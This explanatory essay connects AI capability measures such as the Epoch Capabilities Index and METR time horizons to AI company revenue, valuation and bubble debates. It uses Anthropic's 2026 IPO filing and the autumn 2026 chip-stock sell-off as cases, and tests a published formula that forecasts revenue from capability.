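# AI capability progress and AI company valuations: how they are connected and how to forecast them together

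## How capability, revenue and company value are connected

Some forecasters of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry try to predict capability, meaning what an AI system can do, as measured by tests. Others try to predict valuation, the total worth of a company implied by its share price or latest funding round. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in autumn 2026, when AI shares fell sharply while test scores kept rising. This makes it hard to justify treating them as one subject, as people often do when they take a fall in share prices as news about the technology.

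An AI company's valuation is connected to the capability of its systems through revenue and profit. Capability makes a system useful to people who are willing to pay for it, and their payments become revenue. The company keeps some of that revenue as profit, and investors pay for a claim on its future profits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a good example because in October 2026 it disclosed its accounts ahead of an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

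### What the capability tests measure

Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer or a grader can mark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score near full marks and the test no longer distinguishes them. To address this, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score.

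The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, relies on overlap. If several models have taken both of two benchmarks, their results show which is the harder. With enough such comparisons, models that never took the same test end up on one scale, and nobody has to set the difficulty of a benchmark by hand. A logistic (S-shaped) curve links a model's index value C to its expected score on a given benchmark:

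expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. A model whose C equals d should get half marks, and one whose C is far above d should get nearly everything right, so its score gives little further information about its capability.

Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. The method doesn't use dates, yet the scores rise roughly linearly over time, which is some evidence that the index tracks a real quantity. Because the index combines benchmark results, developers can raise a model's score by tuning it for well-known benchmarks, and a highly specialized model may score low despite being excellent at its one job.

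The other common measure is the 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model should complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

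When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Steady gains on the index therefore correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, so forecasters who say that capability is "accelerating" need to specify which measure they mean.

### From a capable system to revenue

A long time horizon is weaker evidence of usefulness than it sounds. The people METR timed on the tasks had no prior context, like new hires, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less work than an experienced employee does in a day. The tasks also have clear success criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. Horizons also differ between fields. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a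 model to see and use a computer screen than for software and research tasks, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even a useful system earns nothing until customers adopt it. The spread of an existing capability to more users and uses, which economists call diffusion, can lag for years. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give the example of the electric dynamo, whose productivity gains came late because they depended on changes in how firms organized their work. Revenue can therefore trail far behind capability, and it can also keep growing for years after capability stops improving, as more firms learn to use existing systems.

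A company's revenue also depends on how its models compare with its rivals', because customers choosing between two systems care mostly about which is better. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, which was slow for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributes this partly to a period when its models compared poorly in practical use with those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. If he is right, Anthropic's growth slowed while models across the industry were improving.

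Headlines about an AI company's revenue can refer to either its run rate or its booked revenue. AI companies often publish their run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, usually by multiplying the latest month by 12 (Willison, 2026). If a company sells $1 billion in January and its sales grow by 10 percent a month, its run rate in December is $34 billion, but it has booked only $21 billion over the year. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), while it booked $33 billion in the first nine months of the year (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). Both figures can be correct, because booked revenue measures past sales and the run rate measures the current pace of sales. The run rate predicts revenue for the coming year only if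 customers stay.

Reported revenue also depends on accounting choices. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when Anthropic sells through a cloud provider, it counts the customer's whole bill as revenue and the provider's share as a cost. A company that counted only its own share would report less revenue but the same profit from identical sales.

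### From revenue to profit

AI systems cost a great deal to train and run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55 percent of its $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. After other costs, it had an operating loss of $0.7 billion, about 4 percent of revenue, compared with 184 percent a year earlier.

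Headlines reported a very different number, a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Of that, $72.4 billion was a charge that used no cash. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar instruments, which became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Most of the net loss therefore came from investors valuing the company more highly, which is nearly the opposite of a sign that the business was failing.

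The larger risk is spending that comes before the revenue meant to cover it. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, in this industry mainly chips and data centers. Companies pay for these assets up front but spread the cost over the assets' life in their accounts, so profits look healthier than cash flow during a building boom. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capex at about $765 billion in 2026. A company that rents its computing avoids much of this spending but takes on long contracts instead. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, and EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of this is due by the end of 2030. Thezvi notes that the company owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much computing it uses. Even if capability rises and customers come, the profit could disappear if they come two years after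 the bills.

Value capture is the share of a technology's benefits that a company keeps as profit, and it varies a good deal along the supply chain. According to Wang and Chen, the leading chip makers earn high margins because everybody needs a scarce product, while start-ups that build applications on other companies' models risk selling something that any competitor can copy. If several developers offered equally good models, competition would push prices down towards cost. Customers would then keep most of the benefit, and the developers would earn modest profits even if their models were very capable.

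### From profit to price

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Anthropic set a top price of $78 a share for its IPO. CNA's *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* reports that this values the company at about $1.4 trillion "fully diluted", a count that includes stock options and restricted stock, and at about $1 trillion without them. The offering covers 825 million shares, less than 5 percent of the fully diluted total. The price those buyers pay is used to value the whole company, as it is in a private funding round, which has even fewer buyers. Investors had earlier talked of a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic, but nobody had paid a share price that implied it.

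What should a share be worth? The standard answer in finance is that the price equals expected future cash flow, discounted for time and risk. Cash flow here means what remains after a company has paid its running costs and its capex. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that investors require, and it converts future money into today's: at 10 percent, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. If C₁ is the cash flow expected next year, C₂ the year after and so on, then

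price = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

"Expected" means an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A company with a 10 percent chance of being worth 500 and a 90 percent chance of being worth nothing has an expected value of 50, even though it will probably fail.

The sum becomes simple if cash flow grows at a constant yearly rate g. Each term then equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r), so the terms form a geometric series, and for g below r the series adds up to

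price = C₁ / (r − g)

Suppose a company will produce a cash flow of 1 next year and the discount rate is 10 percent. If investors expect the cash flow to grow 5 percent a year forever, the price is 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20. If they expect 7 percent, it is 1/(0.10 − 0.07), or about 33. Two extra points of expected growth raise the price by two thirds, even though next year's cash flow is the same. The price is this sensitive because most of it comes from distant cash flows. At 7 percent growth, about three quarters of it comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year, and the AI industry of the late 2030s is hard to predict.

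The discount rate affects the price as much as the growth rate does. If growth stays at 7 percent and r rises from 10 to 12 percent, the price falls from 33 back to 20. That 40 percent fall would count as a crash if it happened within two years, even though expectations about the technology and future cash flows are unchanged in this example.

No AI company fits the constant-growth formula yet, since revenue that multiplies in a year cannot keep doing so forever. Analysts instead forecast the early years one by one and apply constant growth only to the years after that, whose combined value they call the terminal value. The valuation is still sensitive to the formula's inputs, because the terminal value often makes up most of the total.

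Share prices can fall even when the capabilities of AI models haven't changed. On November 5, 2026, for example, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had its largest one-day drop in 19 months. CNA attributes the drop to fears of more AI scrutiny, particularly of data center construction, after the Democrats' gains in the US midterm elections. Tighter rules on data centers could lower expected growth or make investors demand a higher return, and either would lower share prices.

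### Fundamental value and bubbles

The right-hand side of the pricing rule, an asset's expected future cash flows discounted for time and risk, is called its fundamental value. A bubble is a price above fundamental value, sustained by buyers' hope of reselling at a higher price. Wang and Chen trace the resale part of this definition to the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and they write the price as P = F + B, where F is the fundamental part and B the bubble part.

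The bubble component, B, can exist even when buyers are rational, because a buyer who thinks the price is too high may still buy if they expect to sell before it falls. B pays no cash, so people will hold it only if they expect it to grow at the rate of return they require. At 10 percent a year, it must double about every seven years for as long as it lasts.

Investors can be right about a technology's importance and still overpay for related companies. The internet became central to the economy, as many investors of the late 1990s expected, but many of the internet companies they bought were worth far less than they paid. Wang and Chen conclude that bubble-like pricing affects some layers of the AI industry, including privately held model developers and application firms with thin profits, while the largest infrastructure companies have substantial earnings to support their prices.

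Showing that a particular price contains a bubble is much harder than defining one. In the earlier example of a share that trades at 33, an analyst who expects growth of 5 percent calculates a fundamental value of 20 and concludes that the bubble is 13. A second analyst, who expects 7 percent, finds no bubble. They agree about the price, next year's cash flow and the discount rate, and disagree only about growth in the distant future, which neither can observe. Economists call this the joint-test problem, because every test for a bubble also tests the model used to estimate fundamental value. A positive result may mean that the price is wrong or that the model is. Wang and Chen credit the point to the economist Eugene Fama, who made it about tests of market efficiency in general.

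A later crash doesn't settle the argument either, because a burst bubble and a two-point rise in the discount rate could equally explain a fall from 33 to 20. Statistical tests that look only at how explosively a price has risen have the same problem, because expected cash flow can also rise fast. Wang and Chen ask for several kinds of evidence at once, such as prices that stay far above estimated value while revenue remains weak, but they concede that this reduces the problem without removing it. That seems right, because accounts and contracts can rule out some growth assumptions as absurd but will rarely leave only one plausible.

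Whether AI capability will keep rising and whether the prices of AI companies are justified are therefore separate questions. Benchmarks and time horizons are direct evidence about capability, but whether prices are justified also depends on customers, competitors, costs and the return that investors demand. Prices could prove too high even if capability rose rapidly for a decade, and they could prove fair even if progress stopped tomorrow, provided that people could still find enough new uses for existing systems.

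## Working out what a bubble claim says

In October 2025, 54 percent of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America said AI shares were in a bubble, up from 41 percent a month earlier, according to *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, an essay from late that year. The answers don't show what the managers expected to go wrong. A manager could say yes because they thought the technology had peaked, or because they expected it to remake the economy but thought the shares were overpriced.

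People who call AI a bubble usually mean at least one of four things:

- Capability will stall, so the products that investors are paying for will never exist.
- Capability will rise, but customers won't pay enough for it.
- Customers will pay, but the profits will go to someone other than the AI companies.
- Profits will come, but share prices or debts have run ahead of them.

Only the claim that progress will stall is about AI capability itself. The other bubble claims assume that AI systems will improve, so they give a forecaster no direct reason to expect slower progress. A crash could still slow progress by cutting off funding.

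### Capability will stall

The essay makes an unusually complete case for a stall. It argues that valuations depend on better capability, that better capability depends on scaling (training and running models with more computing power and data), and that the room to scale further is running out.

The essay begins with evidence that today's products don't justify today's prices. McKinsey found that 80 percent of companies use generative AI and that 80 percent see no significant gain in revenue or profit. MIT's Media Lab reported that about 5 percent of pilot projects quickly raised revenue, but a critic of the essay objected that the 5 percent is a share of all the companies in the study, including those that never adopted the tools. Experiments with workers gave mixed results. Across three companies, programmers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. In a call center, inexperienced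 staff resolved 30 percent more issues an hour, while the best staff barely improved.

AI companies could close the gap by finding new uses for the systems they already have. The author doubts that they will, because many people have had strong reasons to look for such uses for about three years. The author also argues that advertising won't close the gap, since companies such as Facebook earn little per user compared with what AI models cost to train and run. The remaining option is better models, which developers can get by scaling in three main ways.

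The oldest is pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text. It needs ever more data, and Epoch AI expects developers to run out of data in 2028. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2024 that the gains from scaling pretraining had leveled off.

Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens whatever worked. On this point the essay relies on calculations by the philosopher Toby Ord. Researchers have estimated that giving a model 1,000 times more computing power to answer questions improves it about as much as using 100 times more to train it, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. From OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, Ord infers that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten to achieve the same improvement, or a million times more computing (six factors of ten instead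 of three).

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first, Ord says, because developers had spent so little on it. That changes once it costs as much as pretraining. If each costs 1, the total is 2, and doing ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total to 1 + 10 = 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Each further tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by nearly ten. Elon Musk's company xAI appeared to reach equal spending on the two with its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord calculates that another million-fold increase would take a million data centers like the one that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity.

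Developers can also let a model compute for longer on each question, which is known as scaling inference. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time somebody asks a question, so scaling inference makes each sale more expensive for the company. The author adds that more computing might not fix the models' deeper weaknesses. The models don't keep learning from experience, they need far more examples than people do, and they generalize poorly to unfamiliar situations.

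The weakest step is the one from computing power to capability. Training depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and Ord's calculations make little allowance for those gains. Reinforcement learning became a major source of progress just as pretraining seemed to slow down, so another method could do the same. His million-fold figure also rests largely on two models from one company. The history of the electric dynamo gives reason to doubt that three years is enough to find a technology's best uses.

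A stall would show up as a year or more of flat scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index while companies kept spending more on training. Scores rose instead in the year after the essay. In late October, the commentator Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had topped a new benchmark index and looked like a large leap over a model only two weeks older. Three weeks later, *AI #195* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which tied on the Epoch index, though early users of the OpenAI model were unimpressed. The essay could still prove right, because Ord's limit is a matter of cost and developers' costs keep rising.

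### Customers will not pay

Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, made this case in June 2024, and the essay quotes him at length. His team found that AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than a person, but at six times the cost. He accepted that AI made some existing work more efficient but argued that the savings were too small to justify the price. He also doubted the technology's potential, but his point about cost doesn't depend on that, because a very capable system can still cost more than the work it replaces.

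He also guessed that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses didn't become clearer within 12 to 18 months. Revenue since then is strong evidence against him. The forecaster Wildeford reported in *AI is probably not a bubble* that OpenAI's run rate grew from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. Anthropic booked $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

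But revenue doesn't prove that customers benefit. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards they believed they had been 20 percent faster. The tools have improved since, but the trial shows that people can misjudge whether a product helps them, and a company might pay for one for some time before noticing that it doesn't. Some revenue also comes from AI start-ups that are spending investors' money. The strongest evidence against this claim would therefore be companies outside the AI industry renewing year after year, at prices that cover the cost of running the models.

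### The profits will go to others

A reader commenting on Wildeford's article makes this argument using the example of the coding tool Cursor, which can switch between Claude, GPT and Gemini. The reader argues that if developers' products are that interchangeable, valuations could collapse even if AI changes the world and brings in hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue.

Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial bubbles, makes a similar point in *Valuing AI* (Grantham 2026), which he wrote with the investor Jeremy Grantham for the investment firm GMO. He thinks Chinese developers such as DeepSeek may turn AI into a commodity, as happened to broadband and mobile telephone services. He compares this to the British railway boom of the 1840s, which left three lines between London and Peterborough and three between Leeds and Manchester. Passengers benefited from the choice, but returns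 on railway investment fell sharply.

For this claim to fail, an AI developer would have to keep both its customers and its profit margins after rivals had matched its models. Anthropic's record is ambiguous. If Mowshowitz is right about why its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, customers do shop around. But revenue still grew, so most of them evidently didn't leave. Wildeford raises the possibility that a company could build AI able to automate most of the economy. If one company did this well ahead of the others, its product would have no close substitute and the argument would fail.

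### Prices or debts have run ahead of profits

Someone can believe that AI will be enormously profitable and still call it a bubble, as Grantham and Chancellor do. They argue that an impressive invention attracts nearly everyone's money, companies build too much, and prices collapse. The technology then matures and often surpasses what the early speculators hoped for. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value in the dot-com crash, and by January 2026 the company was worth nearly $2.5 trillion. An extreme bubble and a golden era can therefore occur one after the other or overlap.

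Companies can overbuild even when their managers see the danger. Each company fears that if it holds back, a rival will win the whole market, so they all invest, and together they spend more than the market can repay. In the 1840s, someone calculated that Britain's newly approved railways would need at least five times the existing traffic within five years to earn the 10 percent return that investors expected, but investors ignored the warning.

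GMO defines a bubble as any price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, whereas the usual definition is a price above fundamental value. Under a normal distribution, prices would be that high about one year in 44. Grantham says that GMO studied more than 300 such episodes, and that in large, developed stock markets prices had always fallen back to the old trend. The exception is the US market, which still hasn't returned to trend after its December 2021 peak. Grantham says the arrival of ChatGPT interrupted the fall, but a skeptic could reply that the indicator gave a false alarm. A test based only on prices can't separate bubbles from lasting changes in prospects, and GMO did find a few of those changes, including oil after 1970.

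Wildeford agrees that if AI is a bubble, it is probably one of overbuilding. OpenAI planned to grow from about $10 billion in yearly revenue to about $100 billion in three years, and Epoch AI found that no American company had grown that much in under seven. But he thinks the comparison with railways and telephone cables does not hold, because customers use new AI data centers as soon as they open, whereas much of the fiber-optic cable from the late 1990s lay unused for years. Chips can also switch to other work if demand for AI disappoints, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta can pay for much of their building from existing profits. He gave a roughly 30 percent chance that AI-heavy shares would fall more than 20 percent in an AI-driven correction within three years. The outcome he thought most likely, at about 55 percent, was that OpenAI would renegotiate some deals and raise money on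 worse terms while capability kept improving.

Full data centers rebut only part of GMO's argument. They show that people want the computing at today's prices, but not that those prices will ever repay the cost of the buildings and chips. The strongest evidence against GMO would be several years in which cash flow caught up with share prices, so that people who bought near the top still earned a decent return. Whether companies can refinance their debts on normal terms is a weaker test, but the result would come sooner.

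### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 14 percent in the month to October 23, according to The Straits Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. It closed at 11,518 on October 29. Figures in AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop* imply a close of about 8,400 on November 20, 27 percent lower. The index then rose 14 percent in a day and fell 7.9 percent the next, when all its members lost value, according to the German article *Halbleiter-Crash* (2026). Chip shares fell more than 10 percent in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had done so two months in a row, according to the headline of Ehsan (2026), *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

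The wider market's worst day was November 5. ETV Bharat's *US Stock Markets Crash* (2026) and Financial Times columnist Martin's *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* give figures for that day, and International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles 8% For A Second Straight Day* (2026) gives those for the chip maker AMD.

| What fell | By how much | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite (mostly technology shares) | 5.5% | November 5 | ETV Bharat |
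| Nvidia (AI chips) | 9% | November 5 | ETV Bharat |
| Micron (memory chips) | 17% | November 5 | Martin |
| AMD (AI chips) | 42% | October 6 record close to the morning of November 25 | International Business Times |
| Oracle (cloud computing) | Almost 7% | November 5 | ETV Bharat |
| CoreWeave (AI cloud and data centers) | 70% | May peak to November 5 | Martin |
| Dell (servers for data centers) | 11.8% | November 24 | *Halbleiter-Crash* |

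If a crash is a fall of at least 40 percent within two years, CoreWeave had crashed, and AMD had fallen that far at least during trading. The chip index had crashed by November 20 only if its earlier peak was above 14,000. People who had bought it in October had lost a great deal, but on December 2 it still closed 35.9 percent above its level at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

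The index fell past Wildeford's 20 percent mark about a year into his three-year window. This doesn't show that his 30 percent was too low, since events with a 30 percent chance happen often. It also isn't clear that the fall was "AI-driven", as his forecast requires. GMO's warning signs look better in hindsight. In January, Grantham said that the usual signs of a bubble's top had not yet appeared: a collapse in the most speculative shares, much better results for high-quality companies and a slower rise in the market as a whole. By November, CoreWeave had lost most of its value while large, diversified technology companies had held up relatively well, and in late October the S&P 500 was barely above its August peak.

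### What caused the falls

Commentators offered many explanations, and almost none was about what AI systems can do. The main worry in October was about profits and prices, specifically whether revenue could justify a trillion-dollar building program that relied increasingly on debt and on circular deals, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases.

*Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) and *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) link the fall on November 5, as CNA does, to fears for data centers after the Democrats' midterm victories. Voters in several states had also backed local measures to delay or limit data centers. This explanation is the closest to news about capability, because fewer data centers would mean less computing power for training future models. But Martin quotes a strategist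 at Citadel Securities, a trading firm, who expected at least some of the projects to move to friendlier states, with delays and higher costs. It was also unclear how the election result should affect share prices. Shares in Amazon, Meta and Google rose on November 4 because investors thought restrictions would make the companies spend less and leave them with more cash. Investors reversed those trades a day later.

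The war in Iran had driven oil as high as $118 a barrel by the end of October, which raised prices across the economy. After the elections, oil fell below $100 as investors bet that the war would have to end. Cheaper oil helped the rally of November 4, so it can't explain the plunge that followed. Later in the month, proposed US tariffs on 14 trading partners and higher inflation made an increase in interest rates more likely, and higher rates tend to lower share prices by raising the discount rate.

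Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the most important AI chip company, resigned in November and returned 11 days later. Nvidia's shares jumped 31.5 percent on the day he came back, without any change in what AI models could do. *Halbleiter-Crash* attributes part of the jump to short sellers, investors who had bet on a fall and had to buy shares quickly to limit their losses.

Of the four claims, AMD's accounts best fit the one that share prices had run ahead of earnings. Its sales in the latest quarter were 44.7 percent higher than a year earlier, and its managers expected them to grow more than 80 percent in 2027. But even after falling on November 24, the shares cost 88.7 times the past year's earnings, and the company's free cash flow for the quarter had dropped from $1.9 billion to $554 million. AMD's customers were still buying, but investors had become less willing to pay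 so much for future growth.

### Capability and prices move apart

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, is the clearest example of someone who expects both more losses and faster progress. In October 2025 he argued that only artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, could justify the investment that companies were proposing. On November 30, 2026, in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) still called the spending unsustainable and said that the falls were probably just beginning. But he now thought the technology was finally living up to its promises.

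Cahn's main point is that investors had confused AI with capex. They bought shares in the companies that supply data centers, sometimes while refusing to invest in the applications that would have to pay for those data centers. He describes each buyer as relying on the next one to push the price higher, which is the resale motive in the standard definition of a bubble. When new buyers stopped coming, prices fell quickly.

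Cahn's evidence of progress is a list of skills he says AI gained within six months, including hardware engineering, chip design and battery research at the level of someone with a PhD. He also reports that some start-ups can improve all their test results by switching to a newer model. He says he sees such data at least six months before stock market investors do, which may be true of an early investor. But he offers demonstrations and company reports rather than the measurements a forecaster would want, and he earns his living by backing AI start-ups. His account deserves more weight because the model releases that Mowshowitz described point the same way.

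In February 2026, software companies' shares fell because AI was getting better. The drop came after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork assistant do legal, sales and other office work. Investors worried that customers would use AI to do what they had been paying software companies for. In the pricing formula, better AI lowered the cash flows investors expected from those companies many years ahead. Cahn refers to the same worry when he says there are now "terminal value questions" about software businesses.

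Later that month the research firm Citrini extended the worry to the whole economy in a scenario that it said was not a prediction. In the scenario, AI has worked very well by 2028, and companies have replaced office workers with it. Those workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut more staff, and the stock market falls. Economists can reasonably dispute the assumption that workers would lose income faster than the savings from AI create new spending, but the scenario shows how AI's success could lead to a general fall in share prices.

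The software case also suggests how to tell a stall in AI progress from other bad news. If investors came to believe that AI had stopped improving, shares in chip makers should fall and shares in the software companies that AI threatens should rise. If both groups fell, the more likely explanation would be higher interest rates or investors becoming more cautious in general.

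## Forecasting revenue from capability

If better AI systems make AI companies more valuable, the effect should appear first in their revenue. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, published a formula that predicts the leading AI developer's revenue from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Three months later, Anthropic's accounts provided some of the data needed to test it.

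### From index points to dollars

The project counts only companies that develop AI models, which excludes Nvidia, and takes the run rate of whichever earns the most at the time. So far, that run rate has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If the leader earns R₀ when the index stands at E₀, then at a later index value E it should earn

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

A forecaster also needs a projection of the index. The project puts it at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year. Anthropic led at that point, with a reported revenue run rate of $65 billion at the end of July. In a year the index would reach 176, and the formula would give ten times the revenue, or $650 billion. A gain of 5 points, about four months of progress, would multiply revenue by 10^(5/15), or roughly 2.2.

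Using the index lets the forecast respond if progress changes speed, for example because companies build data centers more slowly or because AI systems start to speed up AI research. If the index gained only 10 points a year, the formula would predict 4.6-fold growth, and if it gained 20, about 22-fold. A trend fitted to the calendar would be simpler, but it assumes that progress will continue at its old pace, so it would predict tenfold growth in both cases.

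The index also connects revenue to the rest of the project's model, which is built on effective compute. In that model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of index points, b, and so multiplies revenue by 10^(b/15). Revenue that is an exponential function of the index is therefore a power function of effective compute.

If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index rises 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold every year. Anthropic grew that fast for several years, but the project expects growth to slow soon, and its forecasters' median estimates of current growth are 5 to 7 times a year. They chose these lower numbers partly by intuition, to allow for things the formula leaves out, such as profit margins and how companies divide their computing power. At those rates, revenue grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points. Anthropic's run rate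 would then reach $325 billion to $455 billion by the end of July 2027, around half to two thirds of what the unadjusted formula gives.

### Running the formula in reverse

The project designed the method to forecast the date of a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. It originally used METR's time horizons for this, but it isn't clear what length of task corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite length does. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the time-horizon trend will bend upward, so their predicted dates differ greatly.

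For the revenue version, a forecaster guesses how much the leading developer will be earning when it has just reached the milestone. Rearranging the formula gives the index value that goes with that revenue:

E = E₀ + 15 × log₁₀(R/R₀)

The project's model of effective compute then gives the date when the index should reach the required level. If a forecaster guesses $650 billion, the index has to reach 176, which takes a year at the current pace. If the guess is $6.5 trillion, the index has to reach 191, which takes two years. At the project's slower growth rates, each extra factor of ten takes 14 to 17 months. Even a tenfold error therefore moves the date by little more than a year, which helps because nobody has any direct evidence about the right number. But this holds only if revenue keeps growing exponentially well beyond any level a developer has reached.

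Revenue is also an indirect measure of coding ability, since a company can increase its revenue by selling to lawyers or accountants. The project gives most weight to another method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers.

All of the project's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That makes sense for estimating when a technology could arrive, but someone forecasting Anthropic's actual revenue also has to allow for restrictions, including the limits on data centers that investors feared in November 2026.

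### The revenue record

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) adds the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that seem to make up most of the market for the most advanced models.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
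| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing several times faster than that, and their growth was speeding up even as their revenue got larger. Adding their revenue together also removes the effect of Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's growth look more dramatic than the industry's.

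At the index's current pace, the formula predicts tenfold growth a year. The combined run rate grew more slowly than that in all three periods, though it came closer each time. Growth may already have slowed within 2026. The run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. The dates and amounts in press reports are uncertain, so You and Bye warn against reading much into this.

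Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI excludes the cloud providers' share of sales from its revenue. Any total that includes both companies therefore mixes two accounting methods, and a direct comparison overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

### Checking the formula against one year

Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5. For this 12.5-point gain, the formula predicts that the leader's revenue would multiply by 10^(12.5/15), or about 6.8.

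In August 2025 the leader was OpenAI, with a run rate of $13 billion. By the end of July 2026 it was Anthropic, whose run rate had reached $65 billion according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The leader's revenue was then 5 times as high, and the formula's prediction was about a third too high. At the project's slower growth rates, the same 12.5 points should have multiplied revenue by 3.8 to 5.1, so the actual increase was near the top of that range.

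Passing this check is only weak support for the formula. The formula could have failed badly if the leader's revenue had grown by half, or fiftyfold, and its link between the index and revenue would then look like a coincidence. But the project fitted the formula to revenue "so far", which includes this year, so the check partly tests the formula on data used to fit it. A forecaster could also have done slightly better without the index, by assuming that revenue would grow at 4.7 times a year, the combined rate for 2025.

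A single check also cannot establish the slope, because the result depends on the company chosen. Growth of 5 times over 12.5 points implies a tenfold increase per 18 points. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025, which makes it possible to compare four versions of the check. The formula predicts growth of 6.8 times in every row.

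| Whose revenue | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's | $13 billion (OpenAI) | $65 billion (Anthropic) | 5 times |
| OpenAI's | $13 billion | $40 billion | 3.1 times |
| Anthropic's | $4 billion | $65 billion | 16 times |
| Both companies' | $17 billion | $105 billion | 6.2 times |

The combined figure is closest to the formula, and the individual companies' figures are far from it. This suggests that capability predicts the industry's revenue better than any one developer's. Forecasting Anthropic's revenue also requires a forecast of its market share, which the index does not measure.

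Correcting for the accounting difference lowers the leader's growth. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to an aggregator's summary, HeadTopics' *Anthropic Files S-1 for ANT IPO with $16.3B H1 2026 Revenue* (2026). If the cloud providers kept a quarter of that marketplace revenue, Anthropic's run rate would be about $57 billion under OpenAI's method, and the leader's revenue would have grown by a factor of 4.4. The quarter is only an illustration, and the contracts may set a different share.

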